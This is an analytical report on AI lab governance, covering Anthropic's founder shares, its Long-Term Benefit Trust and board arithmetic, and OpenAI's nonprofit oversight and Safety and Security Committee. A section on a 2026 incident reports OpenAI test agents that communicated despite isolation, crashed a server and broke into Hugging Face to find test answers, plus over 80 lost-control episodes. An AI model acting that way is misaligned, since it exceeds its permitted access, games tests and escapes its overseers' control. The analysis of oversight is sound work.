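Founder control helps a founder who wants to be cautious. If Anthropic's board delayed a model for six months and the share price fell by a third, angry investors could not vote out the three directors whom stockholders elect or force a sale of the company. In its prospectus, Anthropic tells buyers of Class A shares that they generally cannot affect any stockholder vote "regardless of how they vote", and warns them that its governance may lead to decisions against their financial interests, even in the long term. These disclosures will also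 make it easier for Anthropic to answer a lawsuit from investors who feel misled.

But supervoting shares work just as well for a founder who wants to hurry. They don't mention safety, so the founders make no promise that outsiders could see them break or that anyone could enforce. Musk's control of xAI did not stop the company from abandoning its benefit corporation status, and probably made it easier.

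Investors sometimes push for caution rather than speed. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. The Jerusalem Post recounts that for years before that, the company had resisted shareholder activists who tried to raise those concerns at its annual meetings. Mark Zuckerberg holds 60% of the votes, so any proposal he opposes fails even if every other shareholder supports it. Most such proposals also fail at ordinary companies, and they are usually only advisory, so his votes may not have changed the outcome, but they meant that Meta's management never had to worry about losing.

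Supervoting shares also protect founders only from other stockholders, not from the company's rivals, suppliers or creditors. Zinner calculates that about $70.7 billion of Anthropic's roughly $900 billion in contractual commitments, mostly for computing, falls due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026. Suppliers have contractual rights over when Anthropic can draw financing and what happens if it misses rent. Zinner found no sign that any of them has used these rights to apply pressure, but a long pause in sales would make the bills harder to pay whoever held the votes. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic will not slow its research down on its own and expects to lose to its rivals if it does not use AI to build better AI. If that reading is right, investors are not the main source of the pressure to hurry.

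Nor do stockholders vote on whether to release a model. That decision belongs to managers and, if they bring it to the board, to the directors. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas School of Law, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that he had seen no explicit requirement in the prospectus to leave such decisions to the board. The founders' influence over a dangerous release therefore comes mostly from their jobs. Class F helps them keep those jobs by protecting them from investors, but the trust's four directors are a majority of the board and could dismiss a chief executive. (Mowshowitz adds that the founders, together with the employees, can overrule the trust.)

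### The founders as guardians

Anthropic presents its seven founders as the safeguard, describing them in its prospectus as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". This claim has some merit. They left OpenAI in 2020 and at times took a different position from other companies on safety. They have stayed together for more than five years, while their company's value rose above a trillion dollars. A founder who understands the technology might also notice a danger that nobody foresaw when lawyers drafted the company's purpose clause.

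Two features of the design make the argument stronger at Anthropic than at Meta or SpaceX. A reckless founder would have to persuade three others before the Class F share's votes were cast the same way. The giving pledge also reduces what each founder personally gains from a risky launch. At the offer price of $83, a founder's 240 million shares are worth about $20 billion, of which a fifth, about $4 billion, remains after the pledge. If a launch doubled the share price, the founder would keep an extra $4 billion instead of $20 billion. That is still a lot of money, and a founder who plans to give away the rest may want that to grow too.

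However, the group's seven members are not fully independent of one another. Two are siblings, all seven helped to build the company, and several run large parts of it. People who have spent years on a project tend to make the same mistakes about it, and here outsiders have no vote with which to correct them. For example, all seven may sincerely believe that the world is safer if Anthropic stays ahead, a belief that would justify nearly any launch.

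The argument also depends on who the founders are, so it no longer holds once they leave. Class F does eventually end, but the timing depends on departures and could be decades away, well past the age at which dual-class companies in the research above lost their premium. The whole general vote then passes to Class A holders, the same investors the structure was protecting the mission from. The trust keeps its majority of the board, and the staggered terms slow changes to the board, but the company loses the founders' judgement, which was the reason for giving them the votes.

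A fixed sunset, which Jackson favoured, would limit the damage from founders who had begun to run the company badly. But it would also return power to investors when it took effect, perhaps in the middle of a race to release a dangerous model. A charter could instead tie the extra votes to conduct. For example, the Class F share could lose its votes for a year if the company released a model without first publishing the results of specified safety tests. This would give founders a reason to run the tests and publish the results, and outsiders could easily check whether the company had published them.

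## How does Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust work, and who can overrule it?

The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, so a few outsiders with no financial stake in the company can in principle replace most of its board and, through the board, its chief executive. But Anthropic has published only part of the trust's rules, and people who have studied them disagree about who could overrule the trust.

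### A trust with a purpose instead of beneficiaries

Anthropic's trust is a "purpose trust", which Delaware law permits. Its trustees pursue a stated goal, and it has no beneficiaries. In an ordinary trust, trustees look after property for beneficiaries, such as the donor's children, who can sue if the trustees neglect them.

The trust's single Class T share carries no economic rights, so the trustees gain nothing from it when Anthropic's profits rise. It carries a vote only on the trust's own directors.

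The trust's goal is broader than safety. According to Morley and colleagues, the lawyers who designed it, the trustees must make sure Anthropic combines its pursuit of profit with its mission and the interests of the people it affects. This is close to the directors' own balancing duty. A trustee who wanted to shut down Anthropic's research, whatever it cost stockholders, would probably be exceeding the trustee's role.

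Because the trust has no beneficiaries to hold the trustees to its purpose, the trust agreement lets Anthropic and groups of stockholders who have owned enough of the company for long enough do so. Both have more reason to complain that the trustees are too cautious than that they are too lax. A state attorney general usually enforces charitable trusts on the public's behalf, but the lawyers mention no such role for this trust. If the trustees ignored a serious danger, probably nobody outside the company and its investors could sue them for it.

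### From the trustees to the chief executive

Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees in 2023, after a search that Anthropic says took a year. Since then, the trustees have chosen their own successors. They do so by majority vote and serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit, according to Zinner.

Anthropic has not described any power to veto a new trustee, but the trustees must consult its directors and chief executive about candidates. They must also give advance notice to the board's nominating and governance committee, on which Daniela Amodei sits. Morley and colleagues present the one-year terms as a way for trustees to evaluate each other often. The short terms also let a majority drop a stubborn colleague within a year by not renewing the appointment.

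The trustees can influence the chief executive only through the directors they elect. Those directors do not have to follow the trustees' instructions, but the trustees can replace a director who disappoints them.

Popular AI points out that the prospectus explicitly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. They cannot delay a model, change a safety test or dismiss an executive. When Anthropic announced the trust, it expected the trustees to stay out of ordinary business and concentrate on extreme events. For example, they could make sure managers have an incentive to check future models for catastrophic risks, instead of putting first place in the market above everything else.

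The trustees can ask Anthropic for any information reasonably suited to the trust's purpose. Anthropic can refuse in order to protect customers' confidential information, or if the expense would clearly outweigh the benefit.

Anthropic also has to tell the trustees in advance about certain major actions. loops gives two examples from the charter in force before the listing: the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of most of the company's shares.

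Advance notice does not give the trustees a veto, so to stop a deal they would have to persuade or replace directors before it closed. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, describes the trust as able to block important decisions. This is accurate if it means the trustees can elect directors who will block them. The unpublished rules may also give the trustees a direct veto, but nobody has described one.

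### Who holds the seats

When Anthropic filed its prospectus in late October 2026, the trust and the board each had one vacancy. Kahn's *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (2026) lists the trustees, and 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, also lists the directors.

| Body | Member | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative |
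| Trust | Richard Fontaine | Chief executive of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank |
| Trust | Ben Bernanke | Former chair of the Federal Reserve |
| Trust | Christopher Stubbs | Harvard astrophysicist |
| Trust | Vacant | |
| Board, elected by the trust | Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix |
| Board, elected by the trust | Chris Liddell | Former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors |
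| Board, elected by the trust | Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of the drug company Novartis |
| Board, elected by the trust | Vacant | |
| Board, other seats | Daniela Amodei (chair) | Anthropic's president |
| Board, other seats | Dario Amodei | Anthropic's chief executive |
| Board, other seats | Yasmin Razavi | Partner at the investment firm Spark Capital |

The trust lost its working majority when Jay Kreps, whom it had elected to the board, resigned in May 2026 and left his seat empty. loops presumes he left because of a conflict of interest. Three directors elected by the trust and three others remained. Under the charter that loops read, the chief executive gets an extra vote to break a tie, as long as he is a director and has no conflict of interest in the matter. If the directors had split according to who elected them, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, would have decided the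 outcome.

The trustees could not have dismissed him through the board either. He would have had no extra vote because of his conflict of interest, but a motion fails on a three-three tie anyway.

Narasimhan joined the board only on April 14, so the trust had all four of its directors for less than seven weeks. The trustees caused the rest of the delay, because they can fill the seat whenever they find somebody suitable. When Anthropic filed its prospectus, they had left the seat empty for about five months, one of the most important periods for the company's governance since its founding.

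Directors do not necessarily vote in blocs. Hastings may agree with the Amodeis about most things, and Razavi may sometimes agree with the trustees, but the trust's majority matters most when they disagree.

### The employees' say over one director

Even with every seat full, the trust cannot freely choose all four of its directors, because one is a "designated" director. If the trustees fill that seat, or remove the person in it without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse approval and send the question to a vote of Anthropic's employees, as 凤凰网 explains. Zinner, who read the final prospectus, also notes that one of the trust's four seats needs extra approval.

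The trust freely chooses three directors, and the founders can choose another three. The designated director holds the seventh seat, which determines who has the majority.

Suppose the trustees think a new model is too dangerous to release, but the chief executive wants to release it. Three of the trust's directors want to wait, while the founders' three directors and the designated director want to go ahead. The trustees remove the designated director, but the nominating committee objects and the employees vote. If the employees support the trustees, the seat opens up, although the committee could contest the replacement too. If they support the committee, the director stays and the release goes ahead. The launch might also happen before the employees finish voting.

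Mowshowitz probably means this route when he writes that the founders can overrule the trust with the employees' help. If so, "overrule" is a little strong. The founders and employees could deny the trust a fourth director of its choosing, but they could not remove its other three or, as far as the published descriptions go, put their own candidate in the seat. The founders also need the committee to object, and Daniela Amodei is only one of its members.

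The employees might well support a popular chief executive, as OpenAI's did in November 2023. Many of them own stock, so a long delay would cost them money. But some joined Anthropic because of its promises about safety, and they know more about its models than any outside investor. A vote would at least force the managers to explain to staff why they thought the trustees were wrong.

### Can stockholders abolish the trust?

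Stockholders might also change the trust's powers or end it altogether. Morley and colleagues described three ways to make a major change:

- The trustees and the stockholders agree to it.
- The trustees and the directors agree to it, which is possible only until the trust gains the power to elect a majority of the board.
- A supermajority of the stockholders approves it without the trustees' consent.

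The trust gained the right to elect four of the seven directors in February 2026, according to Zinner, so the route through the directors has presumably closed. Anthropic calls the stockholders' power to act alone a "failsafe". It said the required supermajority would rise as the trust gained power, because by then the company would have more experience and the stakes would be higher. Neither Anthropic nor its lawyers said how large the supermajority had to be when they announced the trust.

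AI Lab Watch found two alternative thresholds in an earlier version of the charter. The first required 85% of the voting power, excluding the trust's own stock. The second required the founders, holders of half of the Series A stock (from an early funding round) and holders of 75% of the other voting preferred stock. AI Lab Watch was not sure that these thresholds were the failsafe. If they were, it called Anthropic's description "odd and misleading", but Anthropic might have been describing the trust agreement instead. The Financial Times also gave a figure of 85% of voting power in September 2026.

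Then loops read the charter Anthropic adopted that month and found no provision letting stockholders override the trust or convert its share without its consent. loops concluded that any way of dismantling the trust must be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

Most of these accounts are consistent, since they describe different documents at different times. But Morley and colleagues wrote that the trust agreement, the charter and the related contracts all used the same amendment procedures. If that were still true, loops should have found the failsafe in the charter. Anthropic may have abolished the failsafe since 2023, which would make the trust considerably stronger. Or it may have kept it only in the unpublished trust agreement, which would leave the trust as weak as before and make the weakness harder to see. The public evidence does not show which happened.

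Anthropic's listing has changed the arithmetic in any case. Suppose that the failsafe still exists and that it requires 85% of the general vote. The founders have about 57% of that vote, so outside investors can no longer reach 85% without them. The founders would need another 28 percentage points from the stockholders who hold the other 43%:

$$\frac{85-57}{100-57}=\frac{28}{43}\approx 65\%.$$

The founders and about two-thirds of the other votes could then abolish the trust. Amazon and Google, with their non-voting shares, would have no say. (The alternative that relied on preferred stock has probably lapsed, since preferred stock normally converts into common stock when a company lists.)

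On these figures, the trust is now fairly safe from investors acting alone, though critics worried before the listing that investors would abolish it for being cautious. The founders are now the main threat to it, and investors would readily join them against trustees who kept a profitable model off the market.

One argument for keeping a failsafe is that trustees can be wrong, and since they choose their own successors, nobody else could correct them without it. Fortune (2026) reported on a paper that compares OpenAI with Anthropic and favors Anthropic's governance structure, even though a supermajority of Anthropic's investors can end the trust, a power Fortune calls a "kill switch". A written procedure is probably less damaging than the revolt that brought Altman back to OpenAI in 2023. However, the managers also know about the procedure, and a trustee who expects to lose a stockholder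 vote may not challenge them.

The trust's stock might also end up with somebody else or disappear, and KSL reports that Anthropic planned for both. Even if the new holder had no duty to the mission, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. The only remaining constraint would then be the balancing duty, which would not stop many launches.

### What the trust has done so far

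Anthropic wrote an early version of the trust, called the "Long-Term Benefit Committee", into its investment documents in 2021. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and Anthropic reworked the design in the meantime. The new trust could at first elect one of five directors. That number would rise to two and then three as time passed or the company raised more money, and Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years.

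Anthropic kept this promise more than a year early, but it may have been able to act sooner. AI Lab Watch quoted a clause that tied one of the steps to the date the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion. A comment under the analysis put the total at $13.7 billion by November 2024. If this step was the one that gave the trust its majority, the trust waited well over a year after the company had passed $6 billion. The clause also let the board decide when the company had reached that amount, so the directors who stood to lose control had some influence over the timing.

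The directors chosen by the trust now hold important positions on the board. Hastings is the lead independent director. Narasimhan and Liddell make up the safety and risk committee, so they are likely to see the evidence first when the board examines a dangerous model in detail. Narasimhan also has useful experience from running a company that must test its products for safety before selling them.

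The trustees elect directors and also advise Anthropic's leaders. In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, only to selected organizations, reportedly with the trustees' encouragement. This suggests that the trustees discuss individual models with management while there is still time to change a launch, which is a good sign. But management may have wanted to limit the release anyway, so the case is little evidence of what would happen if the trustees wanted more caution than management did.

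No such dispute has become public, and the trust appears never to have removed a director. The trust may have enough influence that managers drop their riskier plans before the trustees have to object, or the trustees may agree with management about almost everything. An outsider couldn't tell which. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, urges investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. The trust hasn't faced that test yet.

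### Is the trust powerless?

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, first posted on AI Lab Watch, argued that Anthropic had never publicly shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. At the time, the trust elected only some of the directors, stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish it, and its detailed terms were secret.

This criticism is weaker now than when the post appeared. The trust is not powerless, because it can elect four directors and can replace three of them at will and the fourth with some difficulty. The founders' majority also makes it much harder for outside investors to remove the trust. Stokel-Walker finds that changing the structure would now require substantial agreement among several parties.

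The complaint about secrecy has held up better. loops noted that the charter refers to a "Voting Agreement," that the trust appears to be a party to it, and that it might require the trust to elect directors in certain ways. loops wants Anthropic to publish both the Voting Agreement and the trust agreement. On October 22, 2026, four days before Anthropic filed its prospectus, Bilanz still described the trust's terms as undisclosed.

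The prospectus has since revealed more, including the designated seat. That seat is a good argument for publishing everything, because a single clause about one director can decide whether the trust really has a majority. Anthropic could reasonably withhold some information, such as customers' confidential data or security details. There seems to be less reason to withhold the number of votes needed to abolish the trust.

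Anthropic's descriptions of the trust's power also vary. When it announced Bernanke's appointment, Anthropic called the trust "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". When it appointed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, Anthropic wrote that the trust helps the company by selecting directors and advising its leaders. The second description is closer to the trust's legal powers, since the trust is a check on deployment only if the directors it selects choose to act as one.

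### How expert and how independent are the trustees?

Anthropic intends the trustees to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The first five included Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on how to keep AI systems under human control. Only Shah remains from that group. In September 2026, Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which oversees Anthropic's main rival.

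None of the four current trustees has made a career in AI safety research. Mowshowitz thinks the trust is a sound body for corporate governance but not for AI safety. He also expects it to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, which makes this weakness more serious.

Anthropic has defended its choices on other grounds. Daniela Amodei told Kahn that Stubbs had followed the evidence "even when it went against the prevailing wisdom of the field", a reference to a career that includes the discovery that the universe's expansion is accelerating. She praised Bernanke for helping to steer the world's largest economy through a disruptive period. These qualities are relevant because the trustees' main job is to choose good directors, and someone who has managed a financial crisis may do that better than a specialist in machine learning.

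But the trustees also have to recognize when a director is failing. Suppose the safety team reports that a model behaves well in testing, and outside researchers reply that the model can detect when it is being tested. A trustee who cannot judge the dispute must ask someone who can, and the nearest experts work for Anthropic. The trustees could largely solve this problem by giving their vacant seat to a safety researcher with no ties to the company.

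Kevin Frazier, the Texas law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people for such decisions was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He noted that the founders helped choose the first trustees. This could help preserve the mission, since the founders knew what they wanted to protect, but it also raises doubts about the trustees' independence. Some of this doubt applies to later trustees too, because each group chooses the next.

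Another weakness is that trustees who might later want a senior job at Anthropic have a reason not to quarrel with the people who could offer them one, even if they own no stock while they serve. In August 2026, Cuéllar left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, though there is no sign that he did anything improper as a trustee. Anthropic could remove most of this temptation by promising not to hire trustees until, say, two years after they leave the trust.

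## Can OpenAI's nonprofit parent hold the company to its mission?

The OpenAI Foundation has more formal power over OpenAI than Anthropic's trust has over Anthropic. It appoints the whole board of the for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC, and its Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release. But nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the board they are supposed to supervise. An earlier OpenAI board used its greatest power when it dismissed the chief executive, but it had to reverse the decision within five days.

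### From a nonprofit to a public benefit corporation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Training large models soon cost more than donors would give, so in 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit would get everything above that.

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to turn the subsidiary into an independent PBC and leave the nonprofit to do charitable work in areas such as health and education. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities and could have gone to court to stop the plan. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI changed it after "engagement and prompting" from both. The restructuring that closed in October 2025 left the nonprofit in control of the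 company, but with less control than before. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) compares the old and new structures.

| | 2019 to 2025 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Managed the for-profit company | Appoints the PBC's directors and approves safety decisions |
| Mission comes before profit | In all decisions | In safety and security decisions only |
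| Investors' returns | Capped | Uncapped |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the cap | 26%, plus a right to more shares |
| Artificial general intelligence | Reserved for the nonprofit to govern | No special right |

The nonprofit's larger stake, worth about $130 billion at the time, pays for its charitable work but also gives it a reason to want OpenAI's value to rise. Its right to more shares takes effect only if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the nonprofit toward speed. Anthropic's trust has no such incentive.

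OpenAI's tax return for 2024 also omits the word "safely" from its description of the mission, though every earlier return had included it (Fortune, 2026). *OpenAI Report Card*, a website run by critics of the company, overstates this change when it describes it as removing safety from the mission. A tax return cannot amend a certificate of incorporation, and OpenAI promised California that the mission in the nonprofit's certificate would stay as it was.

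### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four directors made the decision: Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and Ilya Sutskever, who was also OpenAI's chief scientist. Investors had no vote. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no board seat, so it had no legal way to reverse the decision.

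By Monday, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had announced that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, even Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to join them unless the directors reinstated the two men and resigned. According to the letter, Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone at OpenAI. Many employees also stood to lose money, since they had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion.

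Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

The board had every formal power it needed, and it appointed two new chief executives that weekend, but it could not make the staff work for them. The employees' threat to resign was credible because Microsoft had the money and the computers to put them straight back to work. If those 700 people had had nowhere to go, the board could have waited for some of them to change their minds.

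It is harder to say how a board would fare in a dispute about safety. The directors gave the staff very little explanation and did not claim that any particular model was dangerous. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for OpenAI's new board, concluded that a breakdown in trust, not concern about product safety, had led to the dismissal. Some employees who signed the letter might have sided with the directors if the directors had shown them evidence of a serious danger.

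The board's failure is also a reason to give overseers smaller powers. Dismissing a popular chief executive threatens employees' jobs and shares, so directors will rarely dare to do it. Delaying one model by a month is much less disruptive and gives staff little reason to revolt.

### What OpenAI agreed to in 2025

The restructuring agreements are a memorandum that OpenAI's nonprofit signed with California and similar commitments to Delaware. The California memorandum (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) ties most of the nonprofit's control to a special class of shares called Class N. While the nonprofit holds these shares, only it can appoint directors of the public benefit corporation (PBC), and it can also remove them.

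The PBC needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission, sell the company or, with a narrow exception, create other shares that can vote on directors. But the nonprofit's board can give up the Class N shares.

Other stockholders can remove directors too. Not For Private Gain found that this takes two-thirds of the stockholders' vote, and that the other stockholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. With 26% of the votes, the nonprofit could not block a removal alone. Its opponents would need

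$$\frac{66.7}{100-26}\approx 90\%$$

of the remaining votes, assuming one vote per share. Even if they succeeded, the nonprofit would choose the replacements.

The PBC's certificate of incorporation must also require its directors to consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security issues. In the earlier example of the $3 billion launch, OpenAI's board may not weigh the money against the risk, as an ordinary PBC's board could.

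This improves on the ordinary balancing duty, but a director who wants to launch can still appeal to the mission by arguing that the revenue will pay for safety research, or that a less careful company will get ahead if OpenAI waits. A court would have trouble telling whether such an argument was sincere. OpenAI also has not published its interpretation of "safety and security", so outsiders do not know which decisions the rule covers.

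### The committee that can halt a release

When OpenAI's board formed the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, Altman was a member and the committee could only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). The agreements make it a committee of the nonprofit and require a contract that gives it an "effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. Its chair, Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, may not sit on the PBC's board.

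The committee can require safeguards, and it can halt a release even if the model passes the tests in OpenAI's safety framework, so it can act on dangers the framework did not anticipate. It also oversees how OpenAI develops its models, so it doesn't have to wait until a model is ready for release.

Its weakness is access to information. Kolter may attend all meetings of the PBC's board and must receive the safety information that the board receives, but these rights will not alert him to a problem that managers have not told the board about.

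Four other promises are meant to make the nonprofit's oversight work:

- The PBC must give the nonprofit the staff, technology and other resources it reasonably needs for its mission, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides.
- Within a year, at least one director besides Kolter must serve only on the nonprofit's board.
- The PBC must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year.
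- The nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for the PBC or a material cut in the rights of the Class N shares. Delaware also gets advance notice of significant governance changes.

The notice gives the attorney general three weeks to study a plan, hire experts at the nonprofit's expense and, if necessary, ask a court to stop it.

### Who can go to court

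The parties to the California agreement are the attorney general and OpenAI's nonprofit, and either can take a dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The agreement gives no rights to employees, users or the public, and it sets no fine for a breach. Delaware's attorney general can also act, because under state law the office represents the beneficiaries of a Delaware nonprofit, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

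Both attorneys general can also use their ordinary powers over charities. If the nonprofit's directors allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons, an attorney general could sue them for breaching their duty to the mission. Before the restructuring, these powers covered more of OpenAI's business, because the nonprofit managed all of it.

The nonprofit could in principle sue as well, since it owns far more than the 2% of the PBC that a stockholder needs to enforce the balancing duty. But most of its directors would be suing themselves, because they also sit on the PBC's board.

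The attorneys general have no financial stake in OpenAI, so they are less likely than its investors to excuse a profitable breach. But they have other priorities, and voters can replace them. California and the nonprofit can also end their agreement at any time by mutual written consent. A future attorney general who wanted to please the company could therefore release it from its promises, much as Schelling's seller could pay the third party to cancel the bet.

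In May 2026, more than 50 labor, philanthropic and civic organizations asked California to revisit the deal, because they could not enforce the agreement themselves (Economic Security Project, *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition*, 2026). California has some grounds to reopen the matter, because its promise not to object depended on OpenAI having told it everything material. But reversing the restructuring would be very disruptive now that investors have put another $122 billion into the company.

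### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it tens of millions of dollars, tried as a donor to enforce its mission. He argued that his gifts had created a charitable trust, and that Altman and OpenAI had breached it by turning the project into a business.

Musk had named California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, as a party to the case, but Bonta asked the court to dismiss him in February 2025 (MLex, *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit*, 2025). Two months later, his office declined to join Musk's side because it did not see how the suit served the public interest (Mathew, *California attorney general declines to join Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2025). A victory could have helped Musk's own company, xAI, even without benefiting the public.

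The case went to trial in the spring of 2026. In May, the jury found that Musk had waited too long to sue, and the judge accepted its finding. Unless an appeal revives it, the case leaves open whether OpenAI betrayed its charitable purpose and sets no clear rule about when a donor can enforce such a purpose. The court let a donor's claim reach a jury, which may encourage other donors to sue, but the verdict gives them reason to do so early.

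At the trial, directors also had to testify under oath about how the nonprofit supervised the company. Their testimony included evidence that OpenAI had not volunteered, and most of what outsiders know about the committee's work comes from it.

### How the committee has used its power

Kolter testified that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions, the committee asked for more data before its final review, which also caused delays. Not For Private Gain, which quotes the testimony, adds that Kolter said nobody at the company pushed back.

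The committee used the nonprofit's power more than once, and OpenAI complied. This is the best evidence that the power is real. Anthropic's trust has no comparable public record.

But the testimony does not show that the committee can win a serious argument. OpenAI has not disclosed which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. A one-week delay to finish some tests would cost OpenAI little, and managers might have welcomed it. The lack of pushback could mean that managers respect the committee, or that it has never asked for anything expensive.

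### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI models that were still in testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The models were running as agents, able to use software tools and take many steps without human direction. The sequence of events below comes mainly from Not For Private Gain, which drew on OpenAI's reports and press coverage.

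| Date in 2026 | What happened | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| From May 12 | Agents meant to be isolated from one another began exchanging messages | A team noticed but did not understand the significance |
| June 27 | Staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test | They advised that stopping the test "was not required" |
| July 4 | Agents crashed an internal server | OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests on July 7 |
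| Mid-July | About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days | OpenAI did not notice |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | OpenAI then realized that its models were responsible |
| July 21 | | OpenAI announced publicly what had happened |
| August | OpenAI found that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities | It paused some training, then restarted its largest training run on August 28 |

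The attack did limited damage. Hugging Face found that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test and had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents also copied some of Hugging Face's private code and compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed or faced reports of similar break-ins by their models, but Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's the most serious, partly because so many agents worked together.

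The most important decisions for the nonprofit came on June 27 and July 7, when OpenAI had evidence that its agents were misbehaving and let the tests continue. These look like safety and security decisions, so if they reached the PBC's directors, the directors should have considered only the mission. There is no public evidence that the decisions reached the directors, or that anyone told the Safety and Security Committee about the earlier warning signs. More likely, engineers and managers made the decisions as part of their ordinary work.

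The agreements mainly guard against a different failure. The attorneys general worried that directors would knowingly choose profit over safety, so they told directors what they may consider and gave the committee the power to halt releases. Neither measure helps much if no director knows there is a decision to make. A better safeguard would be a rule that staff must report certain events to the committee within, say, 24 hours, and that the tests stop until it replies. The committee's power to require safeguards seems broad enough for it to impose such a rule itself.

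OpenAI said that the committee would oversee its investigation. In September, OpenAI released Astra. The committee has the final say on such releases, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of a TechCrunch report. Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents by then, and OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about his view of them. The committee may have examined Astra thoroughly, but the public has no account of why it allowed the release.

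### California goes to court

When California accepted the restructuring, the California Attorney General's Office said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the state had won concessions to ensure "safety will be prioritized". On November 16, 2026, Attorney General Bonta sued both the Foundation and the PBC over the Hugging Face attack.

The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. It mainly alleges that OpenAI tested models without adequate safeguards despite knowing they were dangerous, while assuring the public that it kept them under close control. California could have brought such a case against any company, with or without a nonprofit parent.

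General law probably gives Bonta better remedies. The restructuring agreement sets no penalty, and only the nonprofit signed it. Under unfair competition law, Bonta can seek court orders against the PBC directly, as well as the profits it made from the alleged violations and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the two defendants would owe

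$$80\times 2\times \$2{,}500=\$400{,}000,$$

which is trivial for OpenAI. Courts can count violations in other ways, for example by the number of people a company misled, and the total could then be much higher. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the fine.

According to Xinhua, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had made only 27 of these incidents public. The complaint accuses the company of answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted messages.

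If this is accurate, it also reflects badly on the restructuring agreement. Senior members of the PBC are supposed to be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and OpenAI is supposed to give the office timely information about its operations. The state apparently did not get a clear picture of the problem from those meetings, since it had to issue subpoenas and complains that the picture is still unclear.

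OpenAI disputes the state's account. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri says the suit singles out OpenAI over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

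### Staff and independence

Not For Private Gain, a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, reviewed the company's compliance in September 2026. The group had a reason to look for faults, but it found that OpenAI was complying, or probably complying, with most of its promises. The group's main criticisms were about the nonprofit's staff and the independence of its directors.

The review found no public sign that the nonprofit employs anyone to help it oversee the PBC. The nonprofit hired its first full-time staff only in March 2026, mostly to give away money, and still had no chief executive. The Safety and Security Committee consists of part-time directors who have to judge very complicated technology. Without their own staff, they depend on analysis from the people whose work they are checking. The nonprofit could fix this quickly, because its board makes the final decision on which resources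 it needs.

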